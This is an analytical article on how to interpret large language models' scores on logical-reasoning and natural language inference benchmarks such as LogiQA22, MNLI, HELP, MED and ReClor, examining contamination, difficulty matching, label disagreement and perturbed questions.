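Recht and colleagues illustrate why the models' scores might have moved together, but don't claim to give the true explanation. They give every image a difficulty and every model a skill, and assume that both the spread of difficulties and the chance of success follow normal curves. Old and new scores then fall on a straight line when converted to the probit scale, which expresses a percentage as a position on the normal curve. If the new test is harder on average but its difficulties are equally spread out, every model loses the same amount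 on that scale. GPT-4, ChatGPT and RoBERTa lost 0.38, 0.35 and 0.40 between the two LogiQA sets, which is close to that pattern. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three models, two of them from the same company, and the calculation ignores guessing.

People did not find the new images harder. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had five trained people label 1,000 old and 1,000 new images. The labellers were co-authors, as in the LogiQA22 test, but they saw the old and new images shuffled together. Two had never seen the images before, and the other three had stayed away from the data for six months. Their accuracy changed by between −0.5 and 0.9 points, while three of the leading or widely used models lost between 5.3 and 8.4 points on the same comparison.

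Even if people did equally well on LogiQA22 and the older questions, GPT-4's lower score on LogiQA22 would not show that it had memorised the older ones. Some feature of the newer questions could instead have made them harder for GPT-4 but not for people. The ImageNet models did worse on new images without any sign of having adapted to the old test images. Shankar and colleagues conclude that neural networks have a real problem with small changes in the data, even changes that do not affect people.

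### Why difficulty is hard to match

Recht and colleagues tried to make the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones, and by their measurements they succeeded, with an average selection frequency of 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the old. A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the two sets matched less closely than these figures suggested.

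Each selection frequency came from only about ten crowd workers, so it depended partly on chance. The old images had already passed a strict selection, but the pool of candidates for the new test contained many unclear photographs. An unclear photograph could therefore get a high rating by chance and enter the new test as if it were clear.

Suppose a researcher gives new questions to five people and keeps those that all five answer correctly. A question that only 70% of people can solve will pass this filter about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If the pool contains many such questions, the selected set will be harder than the trial suggested, and a new group will score lower on it.

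Engstrom and colleagues showed each image in both sets to 40 workers and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. Adjusting the models' scores for these new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Measurements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and correcting for that noise reduced the drop to an estimated 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. So about 70% of the original drop came from a difference in selection frequency that did not show up in the first measurements.

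This is compatible with the finding that people did equally well on both sets, because the crowd workers and the trained labellers did different jobs. Some hurried workers may pass over an unclear image that someone who has studied the classes for weeks can still recognise. Difficulty depends on who is taking the test, so scores from a handful of experts are a poor basis for matching the difficulty of questions that a model will answer.

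To match LogiQA22's questions reliably with the old ones for difficulty, researchers would need many people with the ability of ordinary exam candidates, each answering old and new questions in random order. They would use one group's results to pick old and new questions with equal success rates, and a second group's results to check whether those rates were really equal. When Engstrom and colleagues split the original ImageNet ratings in a similar way, the ratings used for selection overstated the true frequency by 2 to 3 points.

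The ImageNet team, Recht and colleagues, ran another experiment that could help separate harder questions from an unfamiliar style. They added about 1,000 of their new CIFAR-10 images to a model's training data and tested it on the rest of the new set. Its accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. The equivalent here would be to train RoBERTa on LogiQA 2.0 plus half of LogiQA22, then test it on the other half. If its score recovered, an unfamiliar style probably caused the original drop. If it stayed near 33%, the questions are more likely to be harder, although several hundred examples may be too few for such a small model to learn from.

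### Steps for judging a reported drop

The checks above work for most claims that a model does worse on new questions, and are best done in this order. The claim about GPT-4's drop on LogiQA22 passes the first two checks but has problems with the third.

1. Work out the margin of error. For scores near 50%, it is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 10 points for 100 questions and 3 for 1,000. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the drop may be luck.
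2. Compare the two tests' format, type of question, instructions and scoring. If the type of question has changed, the drop mainly compares two tasks.
3. Look for a model that cannot have seen either test, was not trained on questions from only one of them, and scores well above chance on the older one. If it falls just as far, memorisation is not needed to explain the drop.
4. Calculate the losses in points, as a share of the margin over chance, and in log-odds. Be wary of any comparison between models that holds on only one scale.
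5. Find out who the human test-takers were, how many questions they answered, and whether the same people took both tests without knowing which questions were new.
6. If the drop is still larger than the controls can explain, look for direct evidence of contamination, for example by searching the training data or by testing the model on altered questions.

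## Why GPT-4 scored low on natural language inference

In April 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was weak at natural language inference (NLI), or judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, as well as on unfamiliar data. Through the API, GPT-4 scored between 46% and 89% on six NLI datasets, and below 65% on four of them. All six were public before the cutoff for GPT-4's main training data, so their newness can't explain the low scores. The datasets' labels and the way the researchers collected GPT-4's answers probably matter more.

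### The six datasets

MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) came out in 2018 and is the best known of the six. Its premises come from many kinds of written and spoken American English, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. *TaxiNLI* (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020) is a subset of MNLI rather than a separate test. It consists of 10,071 MNLI pairs tagged with the kinds of reasoning they require, such as negation, causal reasoning or knowledge of the world.

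In *Natural Language Inference in Context*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) built ConTRoL from online practice tests for police recruitment, medical school admission and company hiring. Candidates read a passage and mark a statement as true, false or "cannot say". The team converted these answers into the three NLI labels. The premises average 452 words, compared with single sentences in MNLI.

Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020) built ConjNLI by taking Wikipedia sentences containing "and", "or", "but" or "nor" and removing, adding or replacing one of the joined phrases. Two experts labelled the results. For example, if a singer began recording in 1889 or 1890, the claim that he began in 1890 is neutral. If an album lasts 9 minutes and 9 seconds, the claim that it lasts 9 minutes is a contradiction, because the experts read such sentences literally.

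MED and HELP both test monotonicity reasoning, which means drawing inferences by replacing a phrase with a more general or more specific one. If every nurse owns a red bicycle, then every nurse owns a bicycle, and every night nurse owns a red bicycle. The first inference, called upward, replaces "red bicycle" with something more general. The second, called downward, replaces "nurse" with something more specific. Neither works in reverse. Negation switches the direction, so if not every night nurse owns a bicycle, then not every nurse does.

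The table gives accuracy in per cent. GPT-4's scores on the chat website come from about a hundred pairs per dataset.

| Dataset | Year | Pairs tested | GPT-4, API | GPT-4, chat website | ChatGPT, API | RoBERTa | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTRoL | 2020 | 805 | 56.40 | 58.18 | 58.45 | 48.76 | 87 |
| ConjNLI | 2020 | 623 | 72.71 | 61.00 | 47.03 | 38.94 | 89 |
| HELP | 2019 | 35,891 | 46.01 | 53.33 | 42.13 | 39.47 | 81 |
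| MED | 2019 | 5,382 | 89.42 | 75.79 | 55.02 | 46.83 | 91 |
| TaxiNLI | 2020 | 10,071 | 60.08 | 75.47 | 57.30 | 49.91 | 97 |
| MNLI | 2018 | 9,815 | 64.08 | 68.00 | 55.40 | 90.02 | 98 |

Several of the RoBERTa scores look too low. On ConjNLI, a program that always answered "neutral" would get 45%, more than RoBERTa's 38.94%. Liu and colleagues call the 623 pairs ConjNLI's test set, but they are its development set. Saha and colleagues report 64.68% on the same pairs for a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, so GPT-4's lead over a trained model is about 8 points rather than 34. RoBERTa's 50% on TaxiNLI is also hard to believe for a model that scores 90% on MNLI, because Joshi and colleagues took 7,728 of TaxiNLI's pairs from MNLI's development data.

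RoBERTa scored 48.76% on both ConTRoL and LogiQA 2.0. This may be a coincidence, but if someone copied the ConTRoL figure into the LogiQA row by mistake, the comparison between RoBERTa's drop and GPT-4's on LogiQA22 no longer holds.

### Newness does not explain the scores

The MNLI result is the clearest evidence against blaming GPT-4's low scores on unfamiliar data. By September 2021, MNLI had been online for more than three years, and hundreds of publications had used it. There are also signs that GPT-4 had seen XNLI, a multilingual relative of MNLI. Yet GPT-4 scored 64% on MNLI, 26 points below fine-tuned RoBERTa. Its best result was on MED, which is much less well known. If unfamiliar data were the problem, GPT-4 should have done better on MNLI than on MED.

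GPT-4's low score on MNLI doesn't show that MNLI was missing from its training data, because seeing this kind of test in training may do little to raise a model's score. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained two language models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and searched the training text for five NLI benchmarks. They marked a test item as contaminated if enough of its text fell within runs of eight tokens that also occurred in the training data. They then calculated the estimated performance gain, which is the score on the whole test minus the score on the unmarked items.

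The gain was close to zero for MNLI, SNLI (an older dataset based on image captions) and αNLI (where the model picks the more plausible of two explanations), although the search had marked large parts of all three as contaminated. Madaan and colleagues suspect that the search mostly found the premises, which come from public texts, without the hypotheses and labels. The search found almost no copies of HANS, a program-generated set designed to defeat simple word-matching strategies. It found a match in nearly every item of ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool existing models. The estimated gain rose sharply at the strictest setting, but the researchers attribute this to the small number of clean items left to compare.

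This is good evidence that contamination did not inflate the NLI scores of those two models. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4, whose training data may have included whole datasets with their labels. A search for exact runs of eight tokens also misses reworded copies.

### Why MED and HELP differ by 43 points

One team built MED and HELP in the same year to test the same kind of logic, but GPT-4 scored 89% on one and 46% on the other. The team's papers describe important differences in how it made and labelled the sentence pairs.

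Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) generated HELP with a program that found words such as "every" and "no" in existing sentences, replaced nearby words with more general or more specific ones from the electronic dictionary WordNet, and assigned the label by rule. The results are often odd. In one pair, the premise is that there is no whisky if there is no water, and the hypothesis is that there is no whisky if there is no facility. The label is entailment, which is correct if "water" means the water supply, a sense that WordNet lists as a kind of facility. Few readers would guess that. The team checked 500 pairs and found 146 of them (29%) unnatural. They kept such pairs because they meant HELP as training data, but Liu and colleagues used it as a test.

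MED went through a much stricter selection. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) report in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* that crowd workers rewrote parts of sentences to produce 15,339 pairs, and three workers judged each one. The team kept a pair only if all three gave the label that the logic required, which left 3,354. For another 3,650 pairs, none of the three gave that label, either because they disagreed with it or because they found the sentences unnatural. The team made more pairs by swapping premise and hypothesis, and added 1,314 from linguistics publications and older test sets. Unlike HELP, which has no such filter, MED therefore consists largely of pairs whose answers people find clear.

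The datasets also use different labels. HELP uses only "entailment" and "neutral", so GPT-4 is wrong whenever it answers "contradiction". MED uses "entailment" and "non-entailment", and Yanaka and colleagues counted a model's "contradiction" as non-entailment. If Liu and colleagues did the same, confusing contradiction with neutral didn't lower GPT-4's score on MED. The chance level on MED is also 50% instead of 33%.

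A rough calculation suggests that HELP's unnatural sentence pairs don't fully explain GPT-4's low score. If GPT-4 missed all of those pairs (29% of the test) and did as well on the rest as on MED, it would score about 63%, which is 17 points above its actual score. The third label and the scoring may account for some of the remaining gap.

GPT-4's result on MED is much better evidence of its grasp of monotonicity than its result on HELP. MED was hard for earlier models. BERT, a 2018 language model, scored 44.7% after training on MNLI, less than the 50.4% it would have got by always answering "entailment". On downward inferences it scored only 22.8%. Replacing "few" with "a few" reverses the direction of the inference, but BERT gave the same answers after the change. Adding HELP to its training data raised its overall score to 71.6%, still well below GPT-4's 89.42%. MED and its answers were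 public, so exposure may have helped GPT-4, but HELP was just as public.

### Unstable answers and unstated conventions

Liu and colleagues observed that GPT-4 did not reliably produce the required labels in the NLI tests, although it followed the instructions for multiple-choice questions. The prompt asked for the letter "e", "c" or "n", and the program scored answers strictly, so a correct answer written as a sentence would have got no credit. The researchers do not report how many answers were unusable.

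The hand tests avoided this problem, so they give some idea of how much unusable answers lowered GPT-4's scores. TaxiNLI consists of MNLI pairs, so the two sets can be combined. By hand, GPT-4 got 148 of 206 right, or 72%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Through the API it averaged 62% on the two sets. Unusable answers may therefore have lowered its score by around 10 points here, although it isn't known how the researchers chose the pairs they typed in. This explanation doesn't fit every test. On ConTRoL the two methods gave almost the same score, and on MED the API score was 14 points higher.

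Even 72% is far below the 90% that fine-tuned RoBERTa scored on MNLI. But RoBERTa had trained on some 393,000 labelled MNLI pairs, so it could learn how crowd workers choose between the labels, an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. GPT-4 had only the definitions in the prompt, with perhaps one example. Those definitions are strict, and "n" means that it is impossible to tell whether the hypothesis is true without further information.

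A model can lose marks on TaxiNLI by following its instructions, as an example printed by Liu and colleagues shows. In the premise, a speaker tells someone that they are right but that the jury may or may not see it that way. The hypothesis is that the speaker thinks the jury would pick up on it. The official label is "contradiction", presumably because the hypothesis sounds confident and the premise does not. But "neutral" is at least as good an answer by the definitions in the prompt.

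Madaan and colleagues provide the best evidence that conventions matter. They tested six base models, which haven't had the later training that turns models into assistants: three from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three from Mistral. The researchers took the answer letter that each model rated most probable instead of letting it write an answer, so every answer was usable. Zero-shot scores were still poor on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI.

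Adding a single solved example to the prompt raised the scores substantially. More than three or four examples added little, and the gains stopped at around ten. One example is far too little to teach a model logic, so it must mainly have shown the model what the task required. αNLI, in which the model only picks the more plausible of two explanations, was the only benchmark with good zero-shot scores. With examples, the best models reached 80–90% on some benchmarks. On ANLI, even the largest models stayed below 70%, though they scored well above a fine-tuned BERT.

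These models differed from GPT-4, which had been further trained to follow instructions. *GLoRE* supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues report that a single solved example raised GPT-4's average over all twelve benchmarks by about 4 points, but they do not give the gain for NLI separately.

Conventions learned on one dataset may not help much on another. In the 2020 ConTRoL experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the language model BART on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI, and it scored only 45% on ConTRoL. Further training on ConTRoL's own pairs raised this to 61%, the best result at the time. Length was part of the difficulty, as the accuracy of BART trained on ConTRoL alone fell from about 65% on passages under 500 words to 40% on those over 3,000.

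### Pairs on which people disagree

Some NLI pairs have no clearly correct label. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI pairs that the largest Llama model had got wrong and found that every one was open to interpretation. They used ChaosNLI, which has about 1,500 pairs each from MNLI, SNLI and αNLI, every one labelled by 100 people. In one pair, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. The label depends largely on whether "sorry" counts as an apology. Of the 100 people, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral.

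In other cases the official label is the minority view. In one example, the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. MNLI's label is neutral, presumably because there could be a third campaign. The Llama model answered entailment, as did 66 of the 100 people.

Replacing the official labels with the majority view of the 100 people changed 32% of the labels for the MNLI pairs, 25% for SNLI and 11% for αNLI. The largest Llama model's score on the MNLI pairs rose from 64.0% to 69.7%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's rose from 57.7% to 67.5%, but one of the Mistral models lost 2.5 points. The models scored much lower on the ChaosNLI pairs than on MNLI as a whole, so the share of disputed labels in the full MNLI dataset is probably lower than 32%.

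The largest Llama model was most accurate where people agreed, and less accurate the more they disagreed. Madaan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the three labels with the proportions of people who chose them. Larger models came closer to the human proportions, but still differed from them much more than one group of people differed from another. Madaan and colleagues point out that it is debatable whether a model should give the majority's label for a pair that splits people 48 to 40.

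Disagreement can explain only part of GPT-4's low score on MNLI. A trained RoBERTa model predicts 90% of the official labels, so purely arbitrary labels can account for at most about 10 of the 36 points that GPT-4 lost. Disagreement and convention probably combined to lower the score. On a borderline pair, a model trained on thousands of similar pairs can predict which label the crowd workers chose, while GPT-4 had to guess.

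A different problem with ConTRoL is that some of its official answers seem to be mistaken. Liu and colleagues print an example about ten television shows: five sitcoms, three dramas and two news-magazine shows. By January seven remain, including all five sitcoms. Liu and colleagues label the hypothesis that no drama remained as a contradiction. But the other two remaining shows could both be news-magazine shows, so the right label is neutral.

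In another example, three athletes win prizes in three sports, and the hypothesis is that Josie was best with the javelin. Liu and colleagues write that she was not, but the clues show that she was. Tanya won the swimming, so Anne and Josie came second and third. Tanya and Anne won the same prizes in the javelin as Anne and Josie did in the swimming, which leaves first prize in the javelin for Josie. Two errors in a handful of printed examples don't establish an error rate for the whole dataset. Four well-educated people averaged 87% on 300 of its pairs, which suggests that most labels are sound, but the wrong labels will keep a model that reasons correctly from scoring 100%.

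### Judging a hypothesis by whether it is familiar

A model can also mislabel a pair by judging whether the hypothesis is true instead of whether it follows from the premise. Suppose the premise is "The bakery closed early on Tuesday" and the hypothesis is "Paris is the capital of France." The hypothesis is true but does not follow from the premise, so the correct label is neutral. A model whose training data contains the second sentence thousands of times may still answer "entailment".

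McKenna and colleagues tested for this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). They asked each model whether a hypothesis was attested, meaning supported by what the model had learned in training, and separately whether the premise entailed it. The models answered "entail" more often for hypotheses they had labeled attested. This alone proves little, since hypotheses that follow from their premises may also tend to be well-known facts. So the researchers replaced each premise with a random one, which made "entail" the wrong answer. The models still chose it more often for hypotheses they had labeled attested.

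Older models had a weakness that looks similar. After training on an NLI dataset, they could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, because crowd workers used certain words more often for certain labels. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this older weakness to quirks in a dataset's training pairs, and the bias that McKenna and colleagues found to facts that a model absorbs in pre-training. A model can therefore show the newer bias even on datasets designed to avoid such quirks, such as ConTRoL, ConjNLI and MED.

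This bias could have lowered GPT-4's scores on MNLI and ConTRoL, which contain many statements about the real world. It is a less likely explanation for HELP, where many hypotheses are about what someone called Tom did, which general knowledge would not make familiar. Liu and colleagues published only overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell from their results whether GPT-4 made this mistake. One could check by sorting its errors by whether the hypothesis is true in reality.

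Because of this bias, training data can distort a reasoning score even when no test question has leaked. The bias can also make a model look better than it is, since a true hypothesis that does follow from its premise will get the right label for the wrong reason.

### Scores of later reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, do much better on most of these tests. In a 2025 update of *GLoRE*, Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 mini and two openly available Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. They scored about 76% to 82% on TaxiNLI, compared with 60% for GPT-4.

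HELP remained an exception. QwQ-32B scored 61.53% and o1 mini 63.69%, although QwQ-32B scored above 90% on both ReClor and AR-LSAT. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that even the best models have trouble with monotonicity or negation. Problems with HELP itself are at least as likely an explanation. GPT-4, an older and weaker model, had already scored 89% on MED, which *GLoRE* leaves out. A model that handled monotonicity as well as GPT-4 did on MED but missed all of HELP's unnatural pairs would be expected to score 63%, which is close to the newer models' scores. The match may be a coincidence, and checking would require people to relabel a sample of HELP.

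*GLoRE* also reports a score of 90.02% for RoBERTa on NaN-NLI, a set of 259 pairs about negation. This is probably a copying error, because no whole number of correct answers out of 259 gives that percentage, and RoBERTa's MNLI score in the April 2023 study was exactly 90.02%. But Liu and colleagues interpret the score as a sign that RoBERTa had learned superficial patterns.

A second evaluation from the same year, *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), covers more models. It introduces LogiEval, a benchmark built from English and Chinese exam questions, which includes 3,402 questions on textual entailment, another name for NLI. Seven reasoning models scored between 75.20% (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) and 83.77% (DeepSeek R1). GPT-4 was not tested on LogiEval, but it scored 56% on ConTRoL, which also comes from exams.

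Six of the seven models still scored 5 to 12 points lower on entailment than on multiple-choice questions about arguments, while DeepSeek R1 scored slightly higher. In 2023, GPT-4 had scored 16 points lower on ConTRoL than on LogiQA 2.0 and 31 points lower than on ReClor, both multiple-choice sets. LogiEval's questions come from public practice materials, so some may have been in the models' training data. The benchmark also has only one official answer per question, so there is no way to tell how many of the remaining errors are on questions where people would disagree too.

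## Altering known questions to see whether the score holds

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can still check whether the model has memorised answers by altering questions that may have been in that data. Each altered question is compared with its original, so the two versions match in topic and source much better than LogiQA 2.0 and LogiQA22 do. But the changes may also make the questions harder, in which case a lower score would not show that the model had memorised the original answers.

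### Choosing what to change

In the earlier question about the number 9 bus, the correct option was B, "the number 9 does not stop at the harbour". Moving this sentence from B to D detects a model that has memorized only the letter, but not one that has memorized the sentence. Changing the buses to ferries makes the sentence harder to recall without changing the logic of the argument.

A bolder change reverses the first premise, so that every bus that stops at the museum also stops at the harbour. B no longer follows, because the number 9, which skips the museum, may or may not stop at the harbour. Option C, which was wrong before, is now correct, and a model that answers B from memory gets the question wrong. But the question has also become easier, since the correct option repeats a premise, so a model could lose the benefit of memory and still keep its score.

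A good alteration prevents a model from answering from memory but keeps the question just as hard for someone who has never seen the original. Checking that the difficulty is unchanged requires controls who have not seen the originals, either people or models, as does comparing old and new tests.

### Shuffling the options

Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, altered the validation questions of ReClor, the original LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0. They shuffled the four options in one version, replaced the correct option with "none of the other options is correct" in another, and did both in a third. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

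| Model and benchmark | Original | Options shuffled | Correct option replaced | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ReClor | 87.35 | 84.05 | 14.54 | 13.12 |
| GPT-4, LogiQA | 43.24 | 52.83 | 10.07 | 16.26 |
| GPT-4, LogiQA 2.0 | 52.30 | 26.16 | 17.31 | 16.86 |
| GPT-3.5, ReClor | 57.02 | 57.34 | 19.19 | 18.47 |
| GPT-3.5, LogiQA | 37.63 | 39.46 | 24.49 | 22.86 |
| GPT-3.5, LogiQA 2.0 | 50.94 | 26.95 | 26.75 | 25.83 |

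The revised version of the article, which cites research from August 2024, has conflicting figures for LogiQA with both changes applied. Its main table lists 16.86% for GPT-4 and 25.83% for GPT-3.5. These are the same as their scores on LogiQA 2.0, so someone probably copied them into the wrong cells. The figures above come from the article's table on step-by-step prompting.

GPT-4's score on ReClor fell 3.3 points when the answer options were shuffled. A random shuffle leaves the correct option in its old place a quarter of the time, so a model that picks remembered letters would get three-quarters of those questions wrong. The 3.3-point drop therefore implies that GPT-4 relied on remembered letters for about 4% of the questions. The drop has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the true share could be anything from zero to 10%. GPT-4 may still have remembered the text of the correct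 options, which shuffling would not detect.

The margin is calculated as if GPT-4 answered all 500 questions. None of the GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 scores on ReClor corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 500, although every other model's score does. The team may have scored only part of the set for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 scored almost 10 points higher on the shuffled version of LogiQA than on the original, and memory of the old order cannot explain that gain. According to the appendix, the shuffled questions also came with a new instruction, so the prompt may have changed along with the order.

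Memorised answer letters seem unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's 26-point drop on LogiQA 2.0, even though the drop halved its score and looks like the best evidence of memorisation. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would have had to rely on remembered letters for 35% of the questions and get only 27% of the others right, which is barely better than guessing. But it scored 58% on the newer questions of LogiQA22.

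A mistake in the answer key is a more plausible explanation. If the key was not updated when the options were reordered, any model would score about 25%, however well it reasoned. GPT-4 scored 26% and GPT-3.5 27%. Alpaca and Vicuna, two small open models that the team had trained on all three benchmarks, fell from 64% to 22% and from 49% to 18%. Some older models that score each option separately kept their scores, so the mistake, if there was one, affected only the version for chat models. The team has published its data, so anyone can check.

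### Was LogiQA 2.0 known to GPT-4?

Bao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have trained on ReClor and LogiQA but had not seen LogiQA 2.0, because that dataset came out later. They therefore call LogiQA 2.0 a reliable measure of reasoning. Hanmeng Liu's team treated LogiQA 2.0 as well known in the April 2023 study. Each view is partly right, because the English wording was new but the Chinese questions were not.

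Bao and colleagues' own results don't fit their view well. If shuffling exposes memorised answer letters, it should lower scores most on benchmarks the model has seen, but it lowered them by far the most on the one they consider unseen.

The two teams also reported different scores for GPT-4 on LogiQA 2.0, 72.25% from Liu's team and 52.30% from Bao's. Liu's team used the test questions and Bao's the validation questions, and their prompts differed. But these differences would probably have affected GPT-3.5 too, and its two scores are only 1.4 points apart. On ReClor, the teams' scores agree to within half a point for both models. Something probably went wrong with GPT-4's answers to LogiQA 2.0 in one of the studies, perhaps in the way a program extracted the answer letters. The 20-point gap between the teams is larger than GPT-4's 14-point drop between LogiQA 2.0 and LogiQA22.

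### Replacing the correct answer

GPT-4's score on ReClor fell from 87% to 15% when "none of the other options is correct" became the right answer to every question. This is below chance, so GPT-4 was not guessing at random. The score on this version is the percentage of questions on which GPT-4 chose "none", so it chose one of the other three options about 85% of the time.

Bao and colleagues designed the change to catch models that pick whichever option looks most like a correct answer without checking that it is correct. GPT-4 may have done this. In one of their examples, type A robots recognise colours, type B robots recognise shapes, and type C robots recognise neither. Two robots are told to pick up red balls. Robot 1 picks up a red square and robot 2 picks up a basketball. GPT-4 chose the option that neither robot can be type C. This doesn't follow, since a type C robot could have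 picked up either object by chance.

Other examples are less clear. One question describes a toothpaste advertisement in which a company surveys five dentists and claims to know what the dental profession knows, then asks which argument has the most similar flaw. GPT-4 chose one in which someone surveys ten voters and claims to know what is best for the nation. The scoring counts this as wrong, but one of the remaining options must have the most similar flaw. Likewise, if the option that most weakens an argument is removed, the second best may still weaken it, so "none" is not clearly correct.

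The scores also depend on how readily a model chooses "none". GPT-3.5, the weaker model, beat GPT-4 on all three benchmarks after the replacement. A program that always chose "none" would score 100% without reading the passage. Bao and colleagues could have controlled for this by replacing a wrong option instead of the correct one in half of the questions, so that "none" was sometimes incorrect.

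They trained Alpaca on LogiQA 2.0 questions, half of which had "none" as the correct answer. It then scored 79% on questions with both changes but only 35% on the originals. The altered questions are supposed to be harder, so the model had probably learned to choose "none" whenever it appeared.

The older models' losses are even less informative. MERIt, for example, fell from 80% to 26% on ReClor, but it scores each option separately, given only the passage and question, so it cannot determine whether "none of the other options is correct" is true.

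Nobody gave the altered questions to people. A human average of 80% would suggest GPT-4 had a serious problem, while an average of 30% would suggest the questions had become unfair. Without that comparison, the size of the drop in GPT-4's score can't show how much its reasoning depends on familiar questions.

Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before answering helped a little. With both changes, its score rose from 13% to 18% on ReClor, from 16% to 25% on LogiQA and from 17% to 22% on LogiQA 2.0. In the robot example, GPT-4 wrote that two options were true and then chose one of them, although it had been told that only one letter could be the answer.

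### How paraphrases restored the score

Bao and colleagues then added logical paraphrases to the prompts, and GPT-4's score on the version of ReClor with both changes rose from 13.12% to 87.66%. They produced the paraphrases with AMR-LDA, which rewrites sentences using laws of logic. For instance, "if it rains, the match is off" becomes "if the match is on, it is not raining". The program added a paraphrase to each option and, where it could rewrite an option, also added a paraphrase of the passage.

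GPT-4 also rose to 55% on LogiQA and 70% on LogiQA 2.0. The researchers conclude that the paraphrases give large models additional details to reason with. But a paraphrase of this kind has the same meaning as the original sentence, so it adds no information, and an increase of 75 points must have another explanation.

The paraphrases may have revealed the correct answer through their form. "None of the other options is correct" is not a conditional statement about the passage, so AMR-LDA may have left it unchanged or turned it into something odd. The correct option would then have looked different from the rest in every question, and a model could have noticed this without using logic.

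The test prompts may also have accidentally included the original correct answer. For training, the team used paraphrases that AMR-LDA's developers had already made for the unaltered benchmarks. If the test prompts used the same files, the option that now read "none of the other options is correct" could have come with a paraphrase of the correct answer it had replaced. This would fit GPT-4's new score, which is within half a point of its score on the original ReClor. It fits GPT-3.5's result less well, since that model scored only 37%, compared with 57% on the originals. Checking the prompts would show whether they included the old answers.

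If the paraphrases revealed the answers, the 87.66% score doesn't measure reasoning. Otherwise, GPT-4 could solve these questions all along, and the 13.12% score badly understated its ability.

### Invented problems and strange content

A researcher can also avoid published questions. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), Konstantine Arkoudas tested GPT-4 on 21 problems. He invented most of them and reworded the rest to make them harder to recognise. The reworded problems included the Wason selection task, a well-known psychological puzzle. GPT-4 solved none of the problems, and Arkoudas concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

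In his first problem, GPT-4 has to choose two random numbers between 1381 and 1453 and multiply them. It chose 1405 and 1421 and answered 1,996,025, but the correct product is 1,996,505. Because the model picks the numbers itself, it is unlikely to have memorized the answer.

Arkoudas argues that we can learn more from examining a few problems closely than from a score on thousands. A multiple-choice test gives full credit for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. He could read GPT-4's explanations and see how it responded when he pointed out its errors. To the objection that people make mistakes too, he replies that GPT-4's errors were signs that it lacked basic concepts such as logical entailment, rather than slips that a careless person would soon correct.

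The explanations are useful evidence that GPT-4 could go badly wrong on simple problems, but they don't support a conclusion as broad as Arkoudas's. He chose the 21 problems himself, and nobody knows how GPT-4 would have done on 21 chosen by someone else. Even if they were a random sample of reasoning problems, a score of zero would mean only that GPT-4 could solve at most about one in six. GPT-4's score on LogiQA22 is also hard to reconcile with a complete inability to reason. The study didn't test familiar versions of the problems, so it can't show whether GPT-4 failed because the problems were new.

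Counterfactual premises are a more systematic way to make familiar knowledge useless. If all fish live in trees and a salmon is a fish, then a salmon lives in a tree. A model that answers from general knowledge will get this wrong. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces seven variants of LogicBench, a benchmark of simple deductions, using distracting text and counterfactual statements like these. People also find valid arguments harder to accept when the conclusion is absurd, so a lower score on such questions is not by itself a sign of memorisation.

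In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from content that makes little sense, so that knowledge of the subject matter doesn't help with the answers. Their program generates a logical formula, uses a solver to work out what follows from it, and replaces the formula's letters with unrelated sentences from the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI. For example, a passage might state that if a chef is slicing onions, two dogs are running on a beach. It follows that if the dogs are not running on the beach, the chef is not slicing onions.

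GPT-4 scored 32.2% on the benchmark's 900 test questions, where guessing would give 25%. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored between 30.0% and 32.4% in five runs. Chung and colleagues didn't trust these figures, since a model can get a question right by luck, so they also asked each question four times, moving every option through all four positions. GPT-4 was right all four times on 12.3% of the questions, and Gemini on 8.0% in the run they compare. Guessing each time would give only 0.4%, so both models could solve some of the questions reliably.

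The researchers also devised a score that gives partial credit. If a model answers c of the four versions correctly, its score is c/4 multiplied by one minus the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how scattered the choices are, from 0 when the model always picks the same option to 1 when it picks each option once. A model that chooses the correct option twice and two different wrong options once each has an entropy of 0.75, so its score is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. GPT-4 scored 22.1% and Gemini 18.1%.

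A low score on DivLogicEval can't be compared directly with a score on ReClor, because the questions are different and probably harder. Chung and colleagues therefore tried to show that ReClor depends less on logic. They told GPT-3.5 to answer without logical reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0, but fell from 32.2% to 28.6% on DivLogicEval.

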